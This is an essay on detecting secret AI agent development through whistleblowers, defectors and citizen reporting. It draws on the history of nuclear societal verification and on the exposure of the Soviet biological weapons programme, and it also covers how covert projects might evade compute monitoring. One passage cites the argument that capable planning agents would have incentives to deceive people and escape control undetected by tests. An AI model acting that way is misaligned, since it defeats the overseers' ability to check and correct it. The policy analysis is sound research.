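# Whistleblowers, Defectors and Citizen Reporting as a Way to Detect Secret AI Agent Development

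## What would insiders be asked to reveal, and why might they be needed?

Governments that agree to limit a technology need ways to check whether the others are complying. They can photograph sites from satellites, meter electricity and send inspectors. They can also rely on people, such as an employee who reports what the company is hiding, a scientist who takes the secret abroad, or a neighbour who notices a building that appears on no official list. Arms-control specialists use the term "societal verification" for checking treaty compliance through reports from citizens and employees, alongside technical inspection. It could also be used for AI. If a law or treaty allowed developers to build AI only as a tool and banned autonomous agents, someone would have to detect secret violations, and the people working on them would be among the few who knew.

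### Tools, agents and agent training

In this debate, a tool is an AI system that works under a person's control and leaves the important decisions to that person. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a clear example because it beats the best human players but can do nothing else. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, which sets out the idea of "Tool AI", puts small language models in the same harmless class because, although they can talk about almost anything, they are neither autonomous nor very capable.

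An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings with little human direction. For example, an agent given a report of a software fault may read the code, change it, run the tests and try again until they pass, while the person who set the task looks only at the result. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about halting AI agents, an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in having direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services, so that it takes actions instead of describing them. (Engineers call these resources "tools", but in this debate a "tool" is an AI system that is not an agent.) Autonomy ranges from systems that propose each action for a human to approve to systems that run continuously unless a human overrides them.

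Agent training is training meant to make a model better at autonomous, many-step work. For example, a developer might give a model thousands of simulated software projects, let it take hundreds of steps in each, and then adjust it to make the behaviour that led to working software more likely. Some cases are much less clear, and an employee might not know whether their work counts as agent training.

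Current law is of little help in drawing that line. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. It also warns that a definition starting at level 4 on a scale of autonomy would in effect exempt level 3 systems, which already plan and carry out many-step actions.

### Who proposes a tool-only rule

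A tool-only rule would permit narrow or tool-like AI and forbid building autonomous general agents. Aguirre (2025) makes the fullest case for such a rule in *Keep the Future Human*. He would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. He argues that such systems would be uncontrollable and would replace people instead of helping them as tools do. He accepts systems with one of these properties and calls for great care with systems that have two. The legal measures he proposes are mostly indirect: mandatory accounting of the computing power developers use, hard caps on that power, strict liability for harm from systems with all three properties, and safety requirements that rise with the risk.

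Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue for a more direct prohibition, under which developers could not build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and governments would tightly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such agents would have an incentive to deceive people and escape control, and that tests on the finished system would probably not reveal it. If that is right, the rule has to apply to development itself, and regulators have to learn about the work while it is in progress.

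Other proposals set different limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends a non-agentic "Scientist AI" but accepts that narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might operate safely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects only to full autonomy, and notes the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could help counterbalance human error. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators measure and cap agency, much as they do emissions. These differences matter to a would-be reporter because the same project could be lawful under one rule and criminal under another.

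No tool-only rule is in force anywhere. The closest bills target superintelligence, which they define mainly by what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a US bill that would ban systems matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks, punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and commit the country to seeking international agreements. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. It also reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. This suggests that at least some people inside these companies would want such a ban to be obeyed.

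A British bill addresses agent training more directly. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would require developers to ensure that training does not reward certain skills, such as breaking into computer systems or acquiring money, where the AI can use them without meaningful human direction. It would also make automated AI research an offence and punish deliberately concealing information from the regulator with up to two years in prison. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. Bills of this type very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it.

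The United States and China have agreed to even less. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither agreement stops anyone from building an agent. Outright bans on agents do exist on a very small scale. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found open-source software projects that accept contributions written with AI help but refuse those from unsupervised agents. These projects' rules restrict the use of agents but not their development.

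### Why a covert programme may show so little

Any agreement of this sort needs a verifier, the state or international body that checks compliance, and an inspected party, the state or company being checked. The inspected party normally begins with a declaration, a formal statement of its sites, projects or use of computing power. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's work into confirming that the declared computing was what the inspected party claimed and ruling out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres.

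Large hidden data centres are easier to detect with instruments, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs power, cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But as Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He compares this to biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The problem would be severe for a tool-only rule, because a tool and an agent can come from the same chips in the same building. They differ in their software: the training tasks, the behaviour that the developers reward, and the freedom to act that they give the finished system, none of which a satellite can see.

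Some of the forbidden work might not need a large cluster. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 technical innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate the total computation in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, had trained all their models on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

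About half of the innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges it small enough to be "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

The finding has limits, and they are serious for agents. Barnett counted published experiments, so failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale are missing. The computation needed is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, and given the trend in hardware, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Most importantly, he studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. Agent training mostly comes afterwards. That later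 stage has generally used much less computation, which would make it easier to hide, but Barnett cautions that this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that agent training relies on.

Discovering a technique is also a smaller job than building a powerful system with it. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. The evidence therefore suggests that a covert agent programme could do its research in one room, but that finishing a frontier agent would probably require a secret data centre or training on a declared cluster under a false description.

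The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects whistleblowers to report undeclared chip clusters, the diversion of chips to secret sites, and prohibited research. Under a tool-only rule, they would also have to reveal the real purpose of declared projects, which may be the one fact that no outside instrument can detect. Designers of AI agreements have proposed technical ways to check a project's purpose, such as automated review of training code, but these work only on machines the verifier already knows about. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods available. Baker and colleagues add that programmes relying on people could start with little preparation, while monitoring devices in or around chips will probably be possible to circumvent until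 research on them is much further along.

### Five kinds of human source

"Insider" covers people in very different positions. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also separates whistleblower programmes from interviews. With people who leave for another state and outsiders who happen to notice something, there are five kinds of source.

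| Source | Usual motive | Whom they tell | Does the inspected party cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower: an insider who deliberately reports wrongdoing | Alarm at the work; sometimes a grievance or a reward | Someone able to act on it, such as a regulator or the verifier | Not necessarily; it may protect reporters or try to silence them |
| Defector: an insider who leaves and hands over secrets | Fear, disillusion, hope of a better life | Another state | No |
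| Citizen reporter: a resident or supplier, say, who notices something odd | Civic duty, worry, curiosity | The verifier, the authorities or the press | Not necessarily |
| Interviewed employee: someone whom inspectors question | Often none; the inspectors chose the person | The inspectors | Yes, it has agreed to the interviews |
| Recruited spy: an insider who stays in place and passes on information | Money, conviction, pressure | A foreign intelligence service | No |

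The categories overlap. An engineer who writes to a foreign embassy out of conscience has a whistleblower's motive, but becomes a defector on leaving the country. The column on cooperation matters most in practice. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class whistleblowing as a method that a state can use without the suspected state's permission, and interviews as one that requires access. Yet they concede that a determined government could physically or digitally block its employees from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these would again require the government's consent.

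Each kind of source can also fail differently. Baker and colleagues observe that the value of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Other countries may find it hard to check one country's intelligence reports. Citizen reporters may see lorries and cooling equipment arrive, but they cannot see the training code.

### Too many people, or too few

One hope is that a large secret project involves too many people to stay secret. The draft treaty adds that people working on a clandestine training run may themselves fear what they are building, which would give them a motive to report it. The worry is that a determined state can choose a small, loyal group and keep it silent. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it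 "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices".

Suppose that *n* people know the secret, and that each has the same independent probability *p* of reporting it in a given year. The probability of at least one report that year is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, an illustrative figure, the chance of a report is about 63 per cent when a thousand people know and about 2 per cent when twenty do. A state that wants to keep the secret can try to reduce either *n* or *p*. In practice, people do not decide independently, since they watch what happens to colleagues who speak. *n* also includes only those who understand what the project is, who may be far fewer than those on its payroll.

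Automation may reduce *n* even if no one intends it to. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, but he expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert programme would then need chips but very few experts, so hardly anyone in it could report it.

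## Where did the idea of societal verification come from, and what does it require?

Societal verification began as an idea about nuclear weapons. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces it to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist and a leader of the scientists' movement that followed the wartime bomb project. In the late 1950s, before either superpower had reconnaissance satellites, several American writers developed the idea into detailed proposals.

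### The duty to report and the million-dollar award

In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) started from the labour that a secret arsenal would need. He estimated that an attacker would want 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a major country, and that each missile took about 400,000 hours of work, including the labour in its parts and materials. The whole force would need 40,000 to 80,000 person-years from almost every technical trade, and a single defector could expose it. Melman therefore proposed "inspection by the people". Disarmament treaties would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect them and help them to move abroad. Citizens could send their reports by ordinary post. To check for interference, the inspectors would keep mailing themselves test letters from all over the country and watch for any that failed to arrive.

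Lewis Bohn, who had written about the idea for the RAND Corporation in 1956, wanted every government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to conceal a violation from the international agency (quoted in Rotblat, 1993, *Societal Verification*). Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation.

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a proposed revision of the UN Charter under which anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum. No nation could penalise an informant, directly or indirectly.

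Szilard added a cash reward in a satirical story of 1961, in which governments told their citizens that reporting a violation was a patriotic duty and offered a million dollars, tax-free, to anyone who did so. The accused government would pay, and would get the money back only if the information proved invalid. An informant could emigrate with his family, or stay at home and collect the award in instalments, reporting to the inspectors every six months to show that he was still alive and free. Each government would have to convince its rivals that it was not cheating, and a government that refused to make such an offer would look suspicious.

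The idea briefly seemed to have political support. In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors, and he replied that he would sign such a proposal at any time. Interest then faded. Bansak (2012) notes that reconnaissance satellites gave verification a new focus, and Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian add that Americans worried about spying.

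Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, re-examined societal verification while the superpowers were negotiating limits on their missiles. He set out four requirements. Enough people must be willing to report violations, and they need a secure way to do so. Someone willing must also learn of the violation and recognise it as one. The authority that receives the report must be able to judge whether it is true.

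Portnoy doubted most of the earlier inducements. He could not see how anyone would deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to leave, if the informant's government was hostile. He also expected little from a legal duty to report, because he thought most people would do nothing if their government plainly wanted silence. He put more trust in persuading citizens that the agreement served their country and themselves.

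### Rotblat's argument

Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War and gave it its present name. He was a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later co-founded Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. He wanted to abolish those weapons. For other weapons, he wrote, verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable, and existing techniques could even verify cuts in nuclear arsenals down to a few per cent of their size. But in a world without nuclear weapons, a state that had hidden a handful could blackmail everyone else. The margin of error in verification would have to be very close to zero, and he did not expect technology alone to achieve that.

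He then argued that no government could cheat with only a few helpers. Hiding an arsenal or building a new one takes complex facilities and many people with specialised skills. The government would run a considerable risk that one of them would report the violation before it could gain anything from the weapons.

These people would have to be willing to speak, and Rotblat relied on law to make them willing. A citizen who gives security secrets to an outside body normally commits a crime, perhaps treason. But if the treaty required every member state to make reporting a right and a duty under its own law, that citizen would be obeying the law. Rotblat admitted that this went against traditional loyalties and that people would need a good deal of education before they acted on it.

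The last part of the argument is moral. People are loyal to their families, their professions and their nations, and Rotblat thought loyalty to the larger group comes first because larger groups offer their members more security. Since nuclear war threatened the whole species, he called for a further loyalty to mankind, which would extend patriotism without replacing it. He believed scientists already felt this loyalty more than most people, because their work crosses borders.

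The first two steps of the argument are in tension. Rotblat needed reporters most under a total ban, when a few hidden warheads would matter most, but a few warheads also require the fewest people who could report them. Portnoy had seen this two decades earlier. He wrote that if each superpower kept well over a thousand missiles, neither could build enough new ones to upset the balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But a total ban, he thought, might fail because a small group of scientists and politicians had put together three or four suitcase-sized bombs.

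As a partial remedy, Rotblat proposed that organisations of scientists keep a register of specialists and watch for changes of job, researchers who stopped publishing, unexplained recruitment of young engineers and large purchases of certain equipment. This depended on closing or converting the weapons laboratories and ending secrecy in research, so that hidden work would stand out. It also assumed that the major powers already wanted abolition and trusted an international authority to enforce it.

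### The 1958 poll

Rotblat's evidence that enough people would report was a poll from March 1958. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, had designed it for Melman's study, and Gallup's institute and other polling organisations interviewed 3,629 people in six countries. They asked three questions:

1. Would you favour a worldwide organisation that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation was making atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles?
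2. If it existed, would you favour making it each person's duty to report any secret attempt to make them?
3. If you knew that someone in your country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you report this to the organisation's local office?

| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection (%) | Favoured a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
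| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Evan expected support to fall with each question, because each required more of the respondent, but in the United States it rose. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while those who would report a violation tended to say that people should obey the law. This is some evidence for Rotblat's belief that a legal duty would change behaviour, at least in a country where people respect the law.

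Across the six countries, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat called the difference significant and concluded that scientists were the key group. But the poll included only 51 scientists and engineers, so even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on their figure would be about ten percentage points either way. Evan also pooled these respondents from all six countries. If most were American, nationality could explain much of the gap, since 80 per cent of all Americans said they would report.

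The wording is also a problem because, as Portnoy pointed out, the third question asked about "someone" making weapons. Nobody knows how many respondents imagined that this might be their own government, and it is much easier to promise to report a criminal gang than a government.

The poll showed that people found the idea acceptable, and a Norwegian survey in 1964 found similar support. Such polls are much weaker evidence of what people would do. Evan himself warned that people probably held these opinions loosely, because the questions were new and hypothetical, though he also expected support to grow once reporting became law. Melman argued that even if only half of those in favour acted, they would be a massive obstacle to secret rearmament. But most of them would never learn anything worth reporting. Detection depends on whether the few who do are willing to risk their jobs or freedom,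 and the respondents risked nothing by saying yes.

### Dictatorships, hoaxes and the stigma of informing

All six countries were democracies, and the most common objection to citizen reporting is that it would fail in a dictatorship. Melman thought that if the Soviet system did not change, inspectors there would have to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring. Rotblat answered the objection using the example of Iraq under Saddam Hussein. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would assume that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The argument about sanctions is convincing as long as nearly every other state has signed, but the argument about reports depends on frightened people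 being able to reach those offices without the police noticing.

Rotblat also accepted that trivial complaints and hoaxes could swamp the system or even cause international crises, and that a government planning to cheat might send false reports to discredit it. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking the good faith of each reporter and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. He was also wary of Szilard's award, since money might encourage people to invent violations. But ignoring anonymous reports would discourage the people in most danger, who have the best reason to hide their names. For secret AI projects, Scher recommends secure reporting channels, including anonymous ones.

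Many well-meaning people would also find it distasteful to inform on colleagues. Rotblat observed that families, schools and trade unions punish those who tell tales, and that bullies exploit this. He thought the stigma would disappear once national and international law approved of reporting, which seems too hopeful. A legislature can repeal a secrecy law, but as Portnoy noted, there is probably no way to protect people from the fear of social ostracism or informal repression.

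No government has had to test these replies. During negotiations on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Mian, Glaser and a colleague proposed a "Rotblat clause" to provide for societal verification and protect those who took part, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

### From informants to satellite images

By then the term had acquired another meaning. In 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms-control official at the US State Department, suggested that a government might invite its citizens to use their phones to help prove that it was not hiding missiles in the woods. She also imagined an app that would link the motion sensors in thousands of tablets. If the tablets all shook at once, analysts could locate an earthquake or an illegal nuclear test. Her main example of what crowds can do was a 2009 contest in which a US defence research agency moored ten red balloons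 in plain view around the country. The winning team recruited helpers through social networks and found all ten in under nine hours. But nobody was trying to hide the balloons or threatening the people who reported them.

*Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by a working group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, defines the term as states or international organisations using information that individuals and expert communities generate. This may mean gathering what people already post online or asking them to produce something new, such as an analysis of a commercial satellite photograph. The group excluded "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". It also rejected the older phrase "inspection by the people", because governments make the final judgement on compliance and because the older idea relied almost entirely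 on whistleblowing, while the public now produces vast amounts of other data.

Some researchers think that this change removed the point of Rotblat's original idea, which was for citizens to hold their own governments to account. *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022) argues that states have co-opted prominent modern efforts to serve American and Western interests, and that these efforts do little to reduce nuclear danger. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023) describe how this happens. Most of the analysts work in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to study sites in countries that their own governments already suspect.

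The change also matters in practice for AI, because Scher expects monitoring of public sources to work mainly against rule-breakers who are not hiding. The older version of societal verification, which relies on insiders, is more relevant to detecting AI agents trained in secret.

### From warheads to software

Rotblat's premise about the limits of instruments applies to AI at least as well as it did to warheads. The closest parallel in the early literature is Portnoy's test case, a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A satellite photograph cannot show how many warheads a missile has, and an inspector would have to stand within a few feet of it to find out. Portnoy hoped that reports from citizens would give each side enough extra assurance to sign a ban, but he advised using them at first only to supplement other methods.

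The premise that cheating takes many people is much less secure, because a covert agent programme might need few researchers. Melman was counting factory labour, and such a programme would need little labour of that kind except to build and run its data centre.

Rotblat's watch on specialists would also be much less effective under a tool-only rule. He assumed that the weapons laboratories would close, so a nuclear physicist who vanished from the journals would attract attention. AI companies, by contrast, would stay in business and keep hiring the same engineers, buying chips and guarding trade secrets. Szilard foresaw this difficulty in his story. As long as a country could legally keep some mobile rockets, their positions were a legitimate secret, and it could not let informants say whatever they liked. His characters solved this by allowing governments to listen in, which would frighten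 most real informants away. Baker and colleagues suggest the gentler solution of limiting the questions put to employees and whistleblowers to a narrow scope that the parties agree on in advance.

Legal protection could carry over largely unchanged, and writers on AI agreements have already revived several of the early proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and rates such programmes as highly feasible within a year. This leaves unresolved Portnoy's objection that a hostile government can stop an informant from leaving. Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare covert frontier AI development a serious offence, even when committed under orders, which resembles the speeches in Szilard's story. The draft treaty on superintelligence treats payment as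 hesitantly as Rotblat did, mentioning that states could pay genuine whistleblowers but warning that this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

Loyalty to humanity is the hardest premise to judge. In all six countries of the 1958 poll, the people most worried about nuclear war were also the most willing to report, and everyone knew that a hydrogen bomb was a weapon. Some AI researchers fear autonomous agents similarly, but others regard them as useful products. An engineer who sees nothing wrong with the work has little reason to risk a career by reporting it.

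## What did defectors expose about secret weapons programmes, and how late?

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the closest historical match to a secret AI agent programme. It broke a treaty, and the Soviets hid it inside a civilian industry whose equipment also had lawful uses. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but well over a decade passed before one of them told the West.

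### A ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969. Britain, which had already abandoned its own, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft also prohibited research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

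By then the Soviet leadership had decided to cheat. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the decision in large part to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering and had concluded that the leadership would pay for it only to develop weapons.

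In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo created the organisation later known as Biopreparat, which officially worked on civilian biotechnology and medicines. Davis, a doctor on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff who later helped to debrief the first defector, estimates in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. The Soviet Ministry of Defence kept its own laboratories running alongside Biopreparat. Every secret activity had a cover story, known as a "legend", so an outsider who learned of work on a dangerous virus, for example, would be told that it was for a vaccine (Zilinskas, 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*).

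### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how the news reached the West. That October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés printed a short report of a germ accident, and early in 1980 it added that the source was a military site near Sverdlovsk. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city, which they had not previously connected with an accident.

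By March 1980 most American agencies were fairly sure that the accident at Sverdlovsk involved biological warfare stocks. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* found a "high probability" that the site still had an active biological warfare programme. The State Department agreed about the accident but dissented on the active programme, because it saw too little evidence that the site was still producing such stocks.

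Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical, partly because most of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time also said he had noticed nothing unusual. As late as 1989, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind after the new Russian government let his team into the city in 1992 and 1993. The resulting study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

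Sverdlovsk is a fair test of citizen reporting. Rumours from ordinary people reached the West within six months. Analysts could tell from them where to look, but not what the laboratory was making or why.

Western governments were also slow to take the threat seriously. Davis coined the term "nuclear blindness" for their belief that only nuclear weapons mattered, and he recalls a senior British official calling the biological threat nebulous in 1979. Intelligence staff were more suspicious. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he said that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed there was a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme is harsher, rating American intelligence on the subject as meagre and often dubious for the 1970s and only slightly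 better for the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In late October 1989, during a trip to France, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He later told a journalist that he had defected out of disgust with the work (Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*).

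Pasechnik's debriefers had expected to confirm a weapons programme, but its scale and purpose shocked them. Davis remembered his heart sinking when he read the first message, because it meant that the Soviet Union was preparing plague and smallpox as strategic weapons, for use against whole populations. Over the following months Pasechnik described a network of institutes across the country that had worked without interruption since the early 1970s, and attempts to engineer plague bacteria to resist antibiotics.

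Pasechnik could describe so much because the institute he directed served the rest of the network. It designed processes and equipment for other sites, including a mill that used a blast of air to grind bacterial and viral mixtures into fine powder, and it worked on spraying germs from cruise missiles. He learned the programme's aims from top-secret papers he received as director. He also knew what Biopreparat's council had ordered and discussed, such as intensive work on plague from 1985 and the covert release of germs by special forces.

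Even so, there were large gaps in what Pasechnik knew. In *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman (1999) report that Biopreparat's managers were reassured that he had not personally been involved in producing weapons, so much of what he could say about it would be hearsay. More surprisingly, Pasechnik told Urban that he learned only after defecting that the work violated a treaty. Early advocates of societal verification proposed a legal duty to report, but it would have meant little to a man who did not know there was a treaty to violate. Most of his staff probably knew less than he did.

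The second major defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, who took the name Ken Alibek in the United States, knew more of the programme than Pasechnik. He became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988 and had approved Pasechnik's trip to France. He resigned in 1992, fled with his family, and gave American officials what he calls their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

Some claims about the programme remain in dispute. Alibek's memoir opens with a 1988 meeting about loading anthrax onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles, and Davis wrote that missiles with plague warheads were available even before 1985. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody ever completed or tested a system for delivering germs by SS-18. An honest insider may not be able to tell whether a plan became a weapon if another organisation was responsible for building it. (Defectors who lie are a separate problem.)

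### How long, and among how many people?

The delay before Pasechnik's defection depends on what counts as the start.

| Starting point | Date | Time until late October 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to expand the programme | End of 1971 | Almost 18 years |
| Signing of the treaty | April 1972 | 17½ years |
| Founding of Biopreparat | 1973–74 | About 15 to 17 years |
| Treaty in force | March 1975 | 14 years and 7 months |

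The last row is the fairest measure of how long insiders left a treaty violation unreported, and the first row is the best measure of how long the expanded programme stayed hidden. The public found out even later. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme existed, and Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993.

Estimates of the workforce vary, mainly because they count different things. *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (Alibek, 1999), a statement to the US Congress, and *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) also give figures.

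| Source | People | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 25,000 | Biopreparat employees in the 1980s |
| Alibek | About 32,000 | Biopreparat employees under him, at 40 facilities; over half of the whole programme |
| Issues in Science and Technology | About 40,000 | Biopreparat employees, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers |
| Davis | At least 50,000 | The Biopreparat system at its height, which included workshops, garages and cover operations |
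| Davis | At least 65,000 | The same, plus about 15,000 at Ministry of Defence sites |
| Issues in Science and Technology | About 70,000 | Scientists and technicians in all the state bodies involved, including about 10,000 in agriculture |

The 70,000 total also comes from Alibek, so it is not independent confirmation of his testimony.

These numbers allow a rough check on the earlier illustrative rate of one report per thousand person-years. According to Alibek, Pasechnik was the first person to defect from Biopreparat in its fifteen years. With 25,000 to 50,000 employees, that is one defection in 375,000 to 750,000 person-years. This understates how often people who knew the secret defected, because the workforce was smaller at first and most employees did not know the whole secret. If only one in a hundred did, the rate would be one defection in 3,750 to 7,500 person-years, still about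 four to eight times lower than the illustrative rate. One defection is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Soviet travel restrictions must have lowered it.

Members of Biopreparat's large workforce eventually exposed it, as Rotblat and Melman would have expected, but by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means to deliver them, according to Leitenberg. If a covert AI agent programme needed only two or three years, a delay even a quarter as long as Biopreparat's would mean that the first report came after the AI agent was finished.

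### What exposure did not stop

Britain shared Pasechnik's information with the United States early on, but for more than six months neither government confronted Moscow. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December 1989 and did not raise it. The future of Germany was at stake, and Gorbachev was losing power at home. The British and American ambassadors finally delivered a private protest on 14 May 1990. That date comes from Soviet documents that Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes. (Leitenberg puts the protest in mid-March and Alibek's memoir puts it in late 1989, but notes made by a Soviet official who received it are better evidence.)

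Soviet officials had used the delay to prepare. Alibek recalls a meeting where officials decided to destroy everything connected with secret work at Pasechnik's institute and make it a genuinely civilian one. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry gave way.

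The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a memo on the programme, which Hoffman describes as a very selective account. That summer officials met in Zaikov's office to write talking points for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to use with his American counterpart on 1 August. The talking points included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." According to Alibek, Biopreparat itself wrote most of the formal reply to the protest, which maintained that all the research was defensive. Western leaders and diplomats pressed the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Leitenberg records that they had no success.

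In January 1991 a British and American team, including Davis, spent two weeks touring four Biopreparat sites. The organisation had been preparing for such visits since 1988, when it gave staff a manual of answers to memorise. At one site Davis found a steel test chamber with a badly dented door and asked whether explosive tests had caused the dents. His hosts said workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit. The team left more suspicious than it had arrived, but the agreed terms allowed it to do little more than look and ask questions.

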